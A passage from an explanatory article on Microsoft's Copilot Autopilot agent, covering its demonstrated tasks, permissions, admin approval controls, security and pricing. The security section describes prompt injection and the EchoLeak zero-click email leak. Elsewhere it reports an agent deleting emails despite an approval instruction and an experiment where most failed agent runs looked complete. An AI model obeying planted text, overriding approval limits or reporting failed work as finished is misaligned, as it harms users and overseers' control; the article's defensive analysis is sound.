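Baeke's experience suggests how much work these ready-made parts save. His agent, DocHelper, does a narrower job than an Autopilot. It converts and summarises the documents people send it and extracts key fields. He started from Microsoft's sample but still warns readers that the code has to do more than they might expect. An office worker who creates an Autopilot in the Copilot app writes no code but has less say in how the agent handles each case.

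### Which AI models it uses

Microsoft's article doesn't name the models behind Autopilot, but it says administrators can see the "top AI models" in their usage reports, so Autopilots evidently use more than one.

An Autopilot may well use Auto, the setting in Home that picks a model for each request, since Autopilot and Home are part of the same app. Spataro writes that Auto balances quality, speed and cost. In Home, the user can change the model before sending a request. An Autopilot can start work while the user is away, so either the user chooses a model in advance or the software chooses one each time.

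Automatic model choice would suit this kind of agent. Most of its work is routine, such as deciding whether a new email is about the cleaning contract, and a small, cheap model can handle that. Drafting a reply to an angry customer needs a better one. The drawback is that a long-running agent's behaviour could change when its model does. A user who has spent a month teaching an Autopilot to write short emails might find them getting longer after Microsoft adds a new model, even though the goal, plan and memories have not changed.

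## What Autopilot does for office workers

Most of the tasks Microsoft suggests for an Autopilot involve coordination, meaning the messages, reminders and small decisions that surround a person's main work. For example, an architect's Autopilot might remind a client about a missing signature but leave the building's design to the architect.

In the table below, "shown" means Microsoft demonstrated the task in its November video or on stage, and "announced" means it has only described the task.

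| Kind of work | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments and deadlines | Tracking promises and decisions, flagging approvals and purchase orders | Flagging shown, tracking announced |
| Replies and meetings | Drafting replies, preparing for the day, gathering material for a meeting | Reply drafts shown, gathering material announced |
| Coordinating colleagues | Drafting a decision document, booking a call, reminding people of what they owe | Document and call shown, reminders announced |
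| Forms | Building an expense report and entering it in a web application | Shown |
| Long projects | Keeping a purchase on track, sending a daily status email, contacting partners | Announced |

The video's segments on flagged decisions, the expense report and the Teams conversation last three minutes in total. They show that an Autopilot can do each task once, under conditions that Microsoft chose. Microsoft's accompanying written summary does not give error rates, the number of attempts or the time spent checking.

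### Commitments and deadlines

In the first demonstration, Autopilot flags a delivery that needs approval and the supplier's purchase order, and the user chooses from the actions it offers. The choices for the purchase order would probably include approving it, rejecting it and asking the supplier a question.

This saves the user from searching for the items, but a ready-made list of actions can also limit the options they consider. A busy manager who sees only "approve" and "reject" may forget that she could ask for a discount.

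Judging how well an agent flags items requires both the share of its flags that deserved attention and the share of important items that it flagged. Suppose ten items need the office manager's decision in one week, and her Autopilot flags 12 items, including eight of those ten. Two thirds of its flags deserved attention, and it flagged eight of the ten important items.

She would notice the four false alarms immediately, but to find the two missed decisions she would have to read her whole inbox, the job she wanted to hand over, or wait for a supplier to complain. A demonstration with two correct flags doesn't show the number of false alarms or missed decisions, because the presenter knows in advance which items matter.

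### Replies and meetings

Microsoft presented an Autopilot called Sebastian at Ignite, its November conference in San Francisco. Sebastian helped its user prepare for the day, coordinated meetings and worked through conversations that needed a reply. This account comes from rquickenden, not directly from Microsoft.

The main example was the queue of 40 ranked drafts for Teams conversations. Nothing in the account suggests that Sebastian sent any of them itself. According to rquickenden, Microsoft was clear that a person still makes the decisions while the agent does more of the preparation.

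Forty is an impressive number of drafts, but it would be more useful to know how many the user sent unchanged, corrected or deleted, because the time saved depends heavily on this. Suppose reading a conversation and writing a reply takes two minutes, and checking a draft takes 45 seconds. Writing 40 replies by hand would take 80 minutes, while checking 40 drafts would take 30. If ten drafts are poor and each needs another minute and a half, the total rises to 45 minutes, still 35 fewer than writing the replies by hand.

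But people don't answer every message. If the user would have ignored 15 of those messages, replying by hand would have taken only 50 minutes, so Autopilot saves her five minutes. She has also sent 15 extra messages, some of which will bring replies.

Short, agreeable drafts may need the most care. A user can approve "Yes, Thursday is fine" in a second, but it commits her to a deadline she may be unable to meet.

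Preparing for a meeting is a safer task because the user reads the material before acting on it and has a chance to notice outdated figures. Herrera lists gathering preparation materials among the tasks Microsoft named in September. For a supplier meeting, Autopilot might find the notes from the last meeting, the current contract and any unanswered questions.

### Coordinating colleagues

In the longest of the three task demonstrations, at 74 seconds, someone mentions the Autopilot by name in a Teams conversation about a product launch. It drafts a decision document (a paper that helps a group make a choice) and books a call. Microsoft describes the outcome as "the whole team aligned".

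A document and a call don't settle a disagreement, and a poor document can hide one. Suppose the finance manager has written, "Fine by me if legal is happy." An agent might record this as approval, and a lawyer who reads that finance has approved the launch may assume that somebody has already settled the legal question. The person who called on the Autopilot could catch the mistake by rereading the conversation if she sees the draft before everyone else does, but Microsoft doesn't specify who sees it first.

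The booking is easier to judge, because people can either make the proposed time or not. If the time is bad, somebody declines and the agent looks for another. But a half-hour call with ten people uses five hours of working time. An agent that books calls too readily could easily take up more of a team's time than it saves, even if every invitation is correct.

Herrera reports that an Autopilot can remind colleagues when their commitments are due. Microsoft has announced this feature but does not appear to have demonstrated it. People usually hesitate before chasing a senior colleague for the third time, partly because it is awkward. Awkwardness doesn't hold back an agent, so Autopilots could send more reminders than people would. If each member of a team of eight had an Autopilot that sent every other member one reminder a week, the team would receive 56 reminders a week.

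### Forms

The expense report is the most complete demonstration because it covers nearly the whole task. The Autopilot turns emailed receipts into line items in the expense application and checks with the user before submitting the report. Microsoft's heading ends with the word "submitted", but the caption underneath mentions the check.

This part of the video lasts 64 seconds. Even at two seconds an entry, an agent would need two minutes to make the 60 entries in a 12-receipt report, so Microsoft probably used a shorter report or cut the waiting time from the video. Speed matters little here because the agent can work while the user does something else.

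Accuracy matters much more. If an agent gets each entry right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, it will get all 60 entries right in only about 55% of reports. At 99.9%, the figure rises to 94%.

Some errors don't come from typing. A hotel may send a booking confirmation and later an invoice for the same stay, and an agent could claim both. It could also claim private purchases if their receipts are in the inbox. If a taxi driver gave the user a paper receipt, the agent won't find it, and she will lose the money unless she remembers the journey.

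Autopilot saves the user the typing and some of the searching involved in an expense report, which could be valuable for a consultant who travels every week. Checking a long report against the receipts still takes several minutes, and someone who claims two train tickets a month might spend as long checking the report as writing it.

### Projects that last for weeks

Microsoft's largest claims about Autopilot concern long projects, for which it has shown the least evidence. It recommends Autopilot to team leads and office workers who want an agent to handle follow-ups, recurring tasks and multi-step work. The video spends 32 seconds on how to direct an Autopilot with goals and routines.

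A full record of a finished project would be a better demonstration. It would list the important events, when the agent detected each one, what it did, and how often the user had to step in. Even one such record would help, especially if Microsoft chose the project before knowing how it would end.

It's hard to predict from short tasks how well an agent will do over weeks. A long project gives it more opportunities to miss something, and an early misunderstanding can affect everything that follows. But it also gives the agent more chances to recover. If it overlooks a supplier's email in the second week, the supplier may write again in the third, and a colleague may ask what happened. There are fewer such chances to correct a wrong total in an expense report once the user has approved it.

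Outages can also interrupt long projects. TechSpot's *Microsoft thinks it can make agentic AI work for the whole company* (2026) mentions one in the week before Ignite, when Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services failed for about a day. An Autopilot depends on those services, so it could have done little while they were down. A worker with her own list of deadlines could still have phoned people, but one who had left the list to her Autopilot might not have known whom to call. Once the services returned, the Autopilot would have had to work out which reminders were late and which no longer mattered.

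Herrera's list also includes contacting partners, which makes mistakes more serious. Sending a colleague a mistaken reminder is embarrassing, but an email that gives a supplier the wrong information about the price the company will pay could weaken the company's position for the rest of the negotiation.

### What it finishes and what it only prepares

Microsoft describes an Autopilot as watching messages, keeping track of commitments, gathering material and writing drafts without asking each time. Mistakes in this work do little harm until somebody relies on it. The agent leaves the delivery approval and the purchase order to the user, and checks with her before submitting the expense report. Sebastian's replies waited in a queue.

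Booking a call, reminding a colleague, sending the daily launch email and messaging a partner all reach other people, and Microsoft doesn't specify which of these actions need the user's approval. The daily email probably goes out without it, because having to approve the email every morning would defeat much of the purpose of automating it. The rules may also differ between employers, since administrators can let agent actions proceed without confirmation.

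Much of the time, an Autopilot changes the user's job from doing the work to checking it. This helps when checking is much quicker than doing. For example, finding a meeting time that suits six people might take an office manager half an hour, but she can see at a glance whether the meeting falls on a day when she is in the office.

Autopilot helps an office worker less when she has to repeat its work to check it. If it summarises a 40-page contract and reports no penalty for leaving early, she can confirm this only by searching the contract herself. Trusting the summary could be reasonable for a cleaning contract but reckless for the lease on the building.

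### Accounts from users

Neither Microsoft nor its early customers appear to have published figures on how much time Autopilot saves or how often it makes mistakes. Sebastian's 40 drafts may be the closest thing to a staff account that includes a number. rquickenden writes that Sebastian "has been used" for these jobs, which suggests that somebody at Microsoft had worked with it before the conference. He doesn't name the person or say how long they used it.

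The lack of customer results is not surprising, since Spataro announced the start of the release to Frontier customers only on 17 November. Herrera reported that a broad release would depend on how testers rate the new tools. Ratings show whether people like an agent, but users can be very satisfied with Autopilot even if it has missed deadlines they don't know about.

Administrators receive reports on adoption, spending, session trends, the most active groups, and the tools and AI models that Autopilots use most. These all measure activity, so an Autopilot that sent too many reminders and booked too many calls would look highly productive.

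Better measures would be the share of drafts that users send unchanged, the share of flagged items they act on, and the number of missed deadlines before and after they start using the agent. An early customer could also ask a few workers to write down every promise, deadline and decision they come across for two weeks, without looking at what their Autopilots have flagged. Comparing the workers' lists with the flagged items would show what the agents had missed.

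A TechSpot opinion column mentions stories of companies whose investments in AI agents have not brought the return they expected. The remark is about agents in general and includes no data, so it is weak evidence about Autopilot. It is still a reason to ask for results from whole teams, because one worker's faster replies can mean more reading for everyone else.

### Failures that look finished

In a technical article about training and testing agents, Microsoft reports a large experiment on how often an agent's failures are visible. The experiment tested AI models, not Autopilot, on tasks that may not resemble ordinary office work, and it isn't independent evidence because Microsoft ran it. But it is relevant to all of the demonstrations because it examines whether a person can tell from an agent's messages that the work is right.

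Twelve models attempted the same set of tasks, in which agents used software tools to change records. After each run, a program checked whether the agent had left the records in the correct state. About 66% of valid runs (79,853 of 121,680) failed this check.

About 67% of the failed runs looked complete from a transcript or a log of the agent's tool calls. A run counted as looking complete if the agent's final message signalled that it had finished and asked no question, the agent had used at least one tool that changes records, and its last tool call had returned no explicit error.

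That comes to roughly 53,700 runs that looked complete but had failed, compared with 41,827 that succeeded. Even if every successful run also looked complete, at least 56% of the complete-looking runs were failures. For these models and tasks, an agent that said it had finished was more likely to have failed than succeeded.

These percentages don't show how often Autopilot fails. Failure rates depend on the model and the difficulty of the tasks, and researchers often choose hard tasks because easy ones don't reveal differences between models. Autopilot could do far better with a stronger model and a simple task, such as filling in an expense form. Like the agents tested, though, it can probably fail without producing an error message or asking for help.

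The article also describes a test in which Microsoft ran one task 20 times on a model before extra training and 20 times after it. Repeated runs matter because an agent may succeed once and fail on the next attempt. If an agent succeeds a third of the time, a presenter who records three takes has about a 70% chance of getting at least one good one. Microsoft doesn't say how many takes it recorded for its Autopilot video, so viewers can't tell whether they are watching a typical run or the best one.

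The experiment suggests that it is worth checking an expense report itself before approving it. Signals like the message "Your expense report is ready, 12 items" looked fine in most of the failed runs, and Microsoft's researchers found the failures by checking the records. An Autopilot user can look for each of her receipts on the form, so that she also notices any the agent left out.

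## Permissions, approvals and security risks

An Autopilot needs access to its user's email and files, and some freedom to act on what it finds there, but the IT department is responsible for the result. Constantin quotes Copilot executive Jacob Andreou as saying of this conflict that good long-running agents terrify IT administrators.

Most limits make an Autopilot both safer and less useful. If it has to ask before every email, it can't follow up with a supplier while its user is asleep, and it can't compare the cleaning quotes with the budget without access to the finance folder.

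Microsoft treats the agent rather like an employee, with its own account, a set of permissions and a record of what it does.

### An identity of its own

Many agents act under their user's identity. The user signs in, and the agent uses that sign-in to access other systems. This is simple to set up, but those systems' logs attribute the agent's actions to the user, and the agent can access everything the user can. The Frontier version of Scout worked this way, according to Microsoft's FAQ for the app.

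An Autopilot has its own identity in Agent 365, so administrators can apply access rules to that agent alone or withdraw its access. They can also restrict a risky agent without locking out the employee it works for, which is difficult when the two share a sign-in. Microsoft (2026) reported in its Ignite update on Agent 365 that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents there since May.

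An agent's identity does not automatically come with a mailbox. According to Daymark's *Microsoft Agent 365 Bringing Identity Governance and Security to AI Agents*, an organisation can link the identity to an "agent user", a special kind of account. Depending on its licences and permissions, this account can have an email address, OneDrive storage and an entry in the staff directory, and colleagues can mention it in Teams. An Autopilot's account, mailbox and files fit this description. Some agents that companies build themselves have similar accounts, and according to Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* (2026), they also have a place in the organisation chart.

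#### Whose permissions it uses

Microsoft writes that Autopilot stays within the tenant's security boundary and respects the permissions the organisation sets. It is still unclear whether an Autopilot can open everything its user can. The agent must be able to read at least part of the user's mailbox, because it collects receipts from there in the demonstration.

In March, Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI for your Frontier Transformation* (2026) described tools that limit an agent to some of its user's permissions and let the organisation audit the agent's access. Suppose the office manager can open 3,000 files, including staff addresses and the burglar alarm codes. Renewing the cleaning contract might require only a dozen of them. An agent limited to those twelve can't leak the alarm codes, but it also can't find the finance manager's note about next year's budget if nobody thought to include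 that folder, and finding such things is the main purpose of Work IQ.

Microsoft's introduction does not explain what information an Autopilot can use when its user's colleague asks it a question. If the finance manager asks the office manager's Autopilot in Teams about the contract, it could answer with everything she can see, and he might learn something from her mailbox that she would not have forwarded to him. Or it could use only what both of them can open, but then it couldn't tell him about the supplier's latest email, which only she received.

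#### How the records tell agent and user apart

Microsoft advises administrators to audit agents in Agent 365 "as you would a user". The audit log covers agents' exchanges with people, tools and other agents. It includes prompts and responses, and can show which Microsoft 365 files an agent opened and the sensitivity labels on those files.

Rencore's *What is Microsoft Agent 365* contradicts part of this, arguing that Purview, Microsoft's compliance system, can't produce a report of which agent opened which document, when and on whose behalf. Rencore sells governance software, so it has an interest in finding gaps. Both accounts may be partly right if the log holds the individual events but no ready-made report combines them. A customer could check by having an Autopilot open a particular file overnight and looking for that event in the log in the morning.

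The records are probably weaker outside Microsoft 365. If an Autopilot fills in an expense form while signed in to the website as its user, the website will record the user as having done it. Similarly, when a user sends a reply that the agent drafted, the company's log may show that the agent wrote it, but the recipient sees only the user's name.

The log also covers users. If the office manager tells her Autopilot that the finance manager never reads his email, her remark may be kept in a record that an investigator can search.

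### The administrator's controls

Administrators manage Autopilot in the Microsoft 365 admin center, the website they already use for accounts and licences.

| Control | What the administrator decides | Default in Microsoft's introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Whether to set up usage-based billing, which Autopilot requires | None; the administrator has to act |
| Access | Who may use Autopilot | Not given |
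| Sessions | Cloud only, or also company-managed devices | Not given |
| Approval | Whether agent actions proceed without a person's confirmation | Not given |

Autopilot is effectively off until an administrator sets it up, because of the billing requirement. The most important unknown is whether its actions require approval by default. If they don't, an administrator who overlooks the setting could let a hundred agents act without approval.

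#### Who may have an Autopilot

Administrators see access requests in the admin center and decide whom to admit. During early access, admission also depends on the Frontier program, which Microsoft changed twice in November. Topedia Blog's *Frontier access now includes Microsoft Teams, Outlook, OneDrive and SharePoint* (2026) reported that people no longer need a Copilot licence for Frontier access. A week later, Topedia Blog's *New unified release preferences in the Microsoft 365 admin center* (2026) reported that Microsoft had merged the Frontier setting with those for standard and deferred releases. Administrators who chose Frontier testers in the summer may want to check who is on the list now.

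According to ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* (2026), Autopilot will become visible to licensed Copilot users at the end of January 2027, or a month later in organisations that have chosen deferred releases. Users who see it won't necessarily be able to use it, and many will presumably ask for access. ChangePilot advises administrators to set a policy for these requests beforehand. A cautious company might start with staff whose mailboxes hold little confidential material and leave the personnel and legal departments until last.

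#### Cloud or company devices

An attacker who takes control of a cloud-only Autopilot can reach the user's mail and shared files but not her laptop. Allowing sessions on managed devices gives the agent access to more resources, but the security team then has more to monitor.

Some tools for monitoring local agents are not ready. ChangePilot lists data loss prevention for local AI agents (rules that stop confidential data from leaving the company) for preview in January and general release in March 2027. It is unclear whether these rules will cover Autopilot sessions. A company that doesn't urgently need local access loses little by choosing cloud only until the rules are generally available.

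#### Which actions need approval

Microsoft's introduction to Autopilot doesn't list the actions that need approval, but there is a list for Scout. Scout asked for approval before it sent an email, posted in Teams, ran a command that could change files or use the network, or modified a file outside the locations the user had approved. It showed the exact content of emails and commands first.

Users could approve a Scout action once, always allow actions of that kind, or deny it. They could also mark folders that Scout needed permission to open. Scout's background work had stricter limits than its work in conversations.

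The stricter background rule made sense for Scout, because nobody was there to notice a mistake. But Autopilot does most of its work in the background, so under the same rule the office manager would often find a list of questions instead of finished work. Microsoft has probably had to loosen the rule or make the questions easier to answer in bulk.

#### What auto-approval changes

With auto-approval, Autopilot acts without waiting for anyone. The user may still find out later, but by then an email to a supplier, for example, will have been sent. A wrong decision by the agent is enough to cause a mistake, whereas with manual approval the user would also have to approve the action carelessly.

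Microsoft advised Scout administrators and users to use modes without step-by-step approval only for low-risk work, and only after reviewing the task, the permissions and the data that a mistake could affect. Administrators could disable these modes for the whole organisation. Microsoft also wrote that Scout was not meant for legal filings, medical decisions or financial transactions that bypass approval. The same advice presumably applies to Autopilot, whose example tasks include purchase orders.

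Microsoft's introduction does not explain whether users can set stricter approval rules than their employer. For example, a lawyer may want to see every message before Autopilot sends it, even if the company has turned on auto-approval.

#### What administrators can see

In addition to Autopilot's own usage reports, administrators can use Agent 365's registry of the agents in the tenant. Virtualization Review's *License to Thrill... Meet Agent 365* (2026) describes a list that shows whether an agent is available or blocked, where people can reach it and who has access to it. In an emergency, administrators can use the registry for the most basic checks, which are whether the agent exists and who can use it.

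Microsoft is also adding controls that give each agent a risk score and reduce its access as the score rises, according to Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026). Some of these controls need Microsoft 365 E7, a licence that includes Agent 365. The shared view of the scores was still in preview in November, so early Autopilot customers should not rely on it yet.

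KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Use Case Classification On by Default* reports that, for organisations in the Frontier program, Microsoft is switching on a system that sorts Cowork activity and agent sessions by use case. It is not clear whether this includes Autopilot sessions, but Autopilot's first customers are in that program, so they have reason to check.

#### Which companies process the data

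Several Microsoft 365 protections did not apply to the AI processing that Scout sent through GitHub. These included rules on where data stays, how long the company keeps it and whether lawyers can search it later. Microsoft did not say in its introduction whether Autopilot also sends AI processing through GitHub.

Administrators have some choice over which AI companies' models Copilot uses. From 9 December, Anthropic's Claude models will be on by default for UK, EU and EFTA organisations that have not made a selection. ChangePilot cites press reports that Claude processing for British organisations takes place in the United States, while for EU and EFTA customers it moves inside Microsoft's EU Data Boundary. These settings apply to Copilot as a whole and may well affect Autopilot too.

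### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text planted in an email, file or web page that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. It works because an AI model receives its user's instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no fully reliable way to tell them apart. For example, a stranger's email might ask any AI assistant reading it to forward recent invoices, and an agent might comply with a request that a person would find strange.

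An Autopilot is vulnerable because it reads private data, reads material from outsiders, and can send information out. It can do all three when nobody is watching.

The best-known case in Microsoft 365 Copilot is EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. An attacker could send someone an ordinary-looking email, and when that person later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could leak information from their work data. The victim didn't have to click on anything, and the email got past a filter that Microsoft had built to catch such messages. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. It said the flaw hadn't affected any customers.

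EchoLeak could expose data, but a successful attack on an Autopilot might also send messages or change files. If the agent saves an instruction planted in an email to its memory as a user preference, deleting the email won't remove the instruction.

Scout tagged emails, web pages and Teams messages as external content so that the model would treat them as data. Microsoft does not mention this in its introduction to Autopilot, though it would be surprising if the company had dropped it. Tagging helps, but the model still reads the text and can still mistake it for instructions. A rule outside the model is stronger. If the software won't send email to a new address until a person confirms it, planted text can't get the invoices sent there without that confirmation, even if it persuades the model. Auto-approval for such emails would remove that protection.

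Risk scores are a second line of defence. In *Agents are your newest insiders*, Microsoft's Abdo (2026) compares agents to people inside the company. Like a dishonest employee, an agent under someone else's control already has a valid account, so checks at sign-in won't stop it. Unusual behaviour might raise its risk score, but the score may not rise in time. CIAOPS's *What is Microsoft Agent 365, really?* warns that an agent with a bad prompt can read files, send mail and rewrite records before anyone notices.

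It is unclear whether anyone has successfully attacked an Autopilot or whether the product has had any other security incident. The lack of a well-known case would prove little so soon after release, because security flaws can take months to become public. Aim Security found EchoLeak in January 2025, and the public learned of it five months later.

### Files that too many people can open

Large organisations have many files that are open to more people than anyone intended. For example, someone might share a salary spreadsheet with the whole company because it is quicker than listing six names, then forget about it. This may do no harm for years, because nobody knows the file is there.

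An AI system that searches everything its user can open will find any sensitive files there, such as salary records. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, calls the lack of guardrails at Copilot's launch "staggering" and describes the AI as having free range across SharePoint. In Chat, the person who asked the question sees the salaries first and can decide what to do about them, but Autopilot may act before anyone has seen them.

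An Autopilot might pass on figures from a spreadsheet that was shared too widely by mistake. Suppose a team asks it for a decision document on next year's staffing costs. It finds the spreadsheet, uses the figures and shares the document with ten people. Microsoft's assurance that Autopilot respects permissions is no help here, because the permissions worked as set but were set wrongly.

Sensitivity labels, which mark a file or email as confidential, are a partial remedy. Microsoft writes that they apply to agents with their own user identities just as they do to people, and that the same is true of information barriers, which separate groups such as two deal teams at a bank. But a label works only if it is on the original file and carries over when the content is copied. Microsoft warned that documents Scout created might not inherit the labels of their source material.

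Labels can also fail because of an ordinary software fault. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential in some users' Drafts and Sent Items folders, although their employers had set rules to prevent it. BleepingComputer reported the fault in February. Microsoft blamed a code error, began releasing a fix, and said that nobody had gained access to information they were not already allowed to see. The harm was limited because the summaries went to the people whose emails they were, but an agent that writes to colleagues could pass confidential information to people who are not allowed to see it.

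An employer's most reliable protection against this risk is to clean up old sharing links before deploying its first Autopilots. It would also help to give the agent fewer permissions than its user has, if Autopilot allows this.

### Mistaken messages to colleagues

Even without an attacker, an Autopilot can tell the sales team that a launch has moved to May when it has moved to March. Most security controls won't catch the error, because the agent has permission to write to the team, the message contains nothing confidential, and nothing about it would raise a risk score. Agent 365 controls identity and access and keeps records of what the agent sent, but it can't check whether the launch date is correct.

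Approval with a preview is the control that fits this risk, because the user probably knows the date. The agent's separate identity may also help a little, because colleagues can see that a message came from Sebastian and not from the user. Some may check before they rebook a venue, but others may assume that the user has read the message.

A user might also try to prevent mistakes by writing a rule into the agent's goal, such as "never write to the board", but the agent may not follow it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described how her OpenClaw agent began deleting emails from her inbox although she had told it to wait for her approval. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. She said the agent had lost her instruction when it condensed the record of a long session.

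Microsoft's security researchers published advice that month on OpenClaw, which is not a Microsoft product. They told organisations not to run it on ordinary work computers, and to test it only on an isolated machine with separate accounts and no sensitive data. Running an Autopilot in the cloud with its own identity follows some of that advice, but the Autopilot also works with real company email, which the researchers wanted to keep away from OpenClaw.

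Yue's instruction was part of the conversation, so the agent could lose it. An approval step that the software enforces does not depend on the agent's memory. Autopilot's approval setting probably works this way, since administrators control it from outside the conversation. A rule that a user types into a goal can probably be lost as Yue's instruction was, so users should not rely on one for anything serious.

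She also needs to know how to stop the agent. Scout users could pause or cancel its work or, as a last resort, shut the laptop, but shutting the laptop does not stop an Autopilot. Microsoft's introduction does not describe a pause button, so it would be worth looking for one before she needs it.

### Approval out of habit

Approval protects the user only if she reads what she approves. Suppose her Autopilot asks for 30 approvals a day and 2% of the proposed actions are wrong. Over 20 working days, she gets 600 requests, 12 of them wrong. If she reads every request carefully, she might catch 11 of the 12. But the right answer is yes 98% of the time, and people quickly learn to approve such requests without reading them carefully. If by the third week she catches only half of the mistakes, she will approve about six wrong actions a month, and the log will record her approval of each.

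Scout's "always allow" option could turn a careless approval into a lasting permission. Someone who chose it to dismiss a prompt about a harmless email might also have approved a riskier one, depending on how broadly the app defined the pattern. If Autopilot had a similar option, it would need a page where users could see and revoke these permissions.

The agent would probably be safer if it asked less often, and only about things that matter, than if it added more prompts. If 25 of the 30 daily requests concern harmless actions that the user can undo, such as updating her own spreadsheet, the agent could do those without asking. That would leave five a day about money, outside recipients or deleted files, few enough for her to read properly.

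Such an arrangement needs auto-approval for some kinds of action but not others. Microsoft says only that the Autopilot setting controls whether agent actions are approved automatically. If one switch covers all actions, an employer will have to choose between 30 interruptions a day and none.

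## How Autopilot was released and what it costs

By early December 2026, Microsoft had released Autopilot only to customers in its Frontier program and had given no date for general availability. Microsoft charges for an Autopilot's work in Copilot Credits, which cost 1 cent each, on top of the $30 per user per month for a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. People outside the company don't yet know how many credits an Autopilot uses on a typical day.

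### From the September event to the Frontier program

Microsoft did not make Autopilot generally available at its customer event on 23 September, held at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington, or with the public announcement two days later. Millward reported that Microsoft planned to start a private preview, a test with a few chosen customers, at the end of September. On 30 October Microsoft scheduled the Frontier release for November, and the release began on 17 November, the day of the Ignite keynote. Spataro wrote that Autopilot was "beginning to roll out", so some Frontier customers may have received it later than others.

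Home and Code took a shorter route:

| Stage | Home | Code | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private preview | None announced | None announced | Planned for the end of September |
| Frontier program | October | Planned for the end of September | From 17 November |
| General availability | 17 November | Expected in December | No date |

Microsoft does not appear to have explained why Autopilot needed the extra stage. Caution is a plausible reason, since users are usually looking at the screen when Home makes a mistake, but an Autopilot can send a wrong message overnight.

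Microsoft's timetables for the app have also been loose. In September it promised broad availability of Code "in the coming weeks", and seven weeks later Spataro used the same phrase. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 features in the conference announcements, of which 76 were generally available and 109, including Autopilot, were previews or limited to Frontier.

Herrera reported in September that a wider release would depend on testers' ratings. That is still the only condition Microsoft has publicly set, and it is unclear what rating would be good enough. The company's November update, published on November 30, does not list Autopilot in its table of contents.

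ChangePilot expects Autopilot to become visible to licensed Copilot users at the end of January 2027. But buckleyPLANET's *Before Anyone Uses Cowork, Set Up Copilot Usage-Based Billing* (2026) cited an earlier Microsoft notice in November and reported that the entry points for Cowork, Code and Autopilot already appear by default. ChangePilot relied on a later notice, so its date is probably more reliable, but administrators may get questions before January.

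Microsoft does not appear to have limited Autopilot to particular countries. It excluded some markets from a related billing change for small businesses, but lifted that restriction on 3 November. Public bodies may have to wait longer for Autopilot, since the November update announced Cowork for Microsoft's US government cloud but not Autopilot.

### What a customer needs

An office worker can't get an Autopilot without help from the IT department, and probably from whoever controls the budget too.

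Microsoft states that Frontier features do not appear without a Copilot licence, but Topedia Blog reported in November that Frontier access no longer requires one. The disagreement should make little difference to Autopilot, because features charged by use need a licence anyway, according to buckleyPLANET. Credits supplement the licence but can't replace it.

An organisation has to opt in to the Frontier program through the Microsoft 365 admin center. Its administrators can then limit Frontier features to certain people or groups, so a worker whose employer belongs to the program may still not have access.

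**Usage-based billing.** According to *New Microsoft 365 Copilot Business subscriptions from CSP Partners* (Asböck, 2026), setting up usage-based billing normally requires an administrator to enable it, someone to create at least one spending policy, and an Azure administrator to supply a subscription to pay for the usage. Azure is Microsoft's general cloud service, which many companies already pay for by use. A spending policy sets who may use credits, on which services, and how many.

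According to buckleyPLANET, only global and billing administrators can create these policies, but AI and licence administrators can edit them. In a large company, the person who runs Copilot may therefore need help from a colleague in billing and another on the Azure team before the first Autopilot can start.

Users not covered by a spending policy see "request access" or "learn more" when they select Autopilot. Microsoft tells administrators to judge such requests for Cowork on policy, cost and compliance, and the same considerations apply to Autopilot. It helps if users say what task they want Autopilot for, because the administrator can't estimate the cost without knowing it.

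### Scout users and individual subscribers

Microsoft does not appear to have announced an automatic transfer from Scout to Autopilot, a date for retiring the Scout desktop app, or a way to bring over an agent's memories and automations.

Autopilot's requirements also differ from Scout's. An organisation that tested Scout has already joined Frontier, but it may not have set up Copilot Credits, and the GitHub Copilot licences it needed for Scout don't cover the cost of an Autopilot.

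Scout users will probably have to create a new agent and teach it their preferences again. Those with the desktop version may be able to save some of this work by copying whatever is still true and useful from Scout's memory file to the new agent.

Individual subscribers can't get Autopilot yet. Herrera reported that Code would reach Microsoft 365 Premium and Pro subscribers through the test program later in 2026, but gave no date for Autopilot. Office Watch's *Microsoft's Copilot Super App* (2026) predicts that home users will get the built-in Office apps first and the agent features later, with usage charges. Microsoft would have to adapt the set-up for them, since a family subscription has no IT department to approve requests or choose a spending limit.

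### The licence and the usage charge

The Copilot licence covers what Microsoft calls everyday AI, such as summarising a document or turning a meeting transcript into bullet points. Microsoft now charges separately, through credits, for Cowork, Code, Autopilot and some of the most advanced AI models.

Microsoft can offer everyday tasks at a fixed price because a more capable model doesn't improve their results, according to Nicole Herskowitz, a corporate vice president for Microsoft 365 and Copilot (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business*). Microsoft's *Copilot Credits* explains that agent tasks vary widely in how much work they need, which makes a fixed price harder to set. For example, an Autopilot that waits for one supplier's reply does far less work than one that reads 300 messages a day and rewrites a spreadsheet after each.

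Paying for a more expensive licence doesn't avoid the charge. Shelton (2026), in *Meter Made*, notes that Microsoft 365 E7 includes the Copilot licence but no credits. Shelton, who advises companies on Microsoft contracts, recommends including expected usage in the business case before signing.

### What uses up Copilot Credits

According to Millward, the number of credits a task uses depends on the AI model, the running time, the amount of background material the agent needs, and the actions it takes. In the cleaning-contract example, an Autopilot would use few credits to recognise a new price in an email. It would use more if it then reread both quotes and the contract, updated the spreadsheet and looked up the supplier on a website.

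Microsoft gives rough sizes for individual tasks:

| Size of task | Credits | Cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Up to 300 | Up to $3 | A weekly status update from a handful of sources |
| Medium | Up to 700 | Up to $7 | A briefing document, spreadsheet and presentation for a meeting |
| Heavy | More than 700 | More than $7 | An analysis of several months of product data, with reports |

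These sizes are a poor guide to what an Autopilot costs, because one goal can lead to dozens of tasks over several weeks. A daily launch email that used 200 credits would cost $2 a day, or about $42 in a month with 21 working days. Whether that is good value may depend on how many people read the email.

Microsoft may also charge for the checks Autopilot makes while watching for news, and for an always-on agent those charges could matter as much as the price of a finished document. If Autopilot checked its user's messages every half hour, it would make 1,440 checks in a 30-day month. At made-up rates of one or five credits per check, that would cost $14.40 or $72, even if the agent never found anything to do. Microsoft may instead charge nothing for such checks or start the agent in some other way.

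### Published rates and real bills

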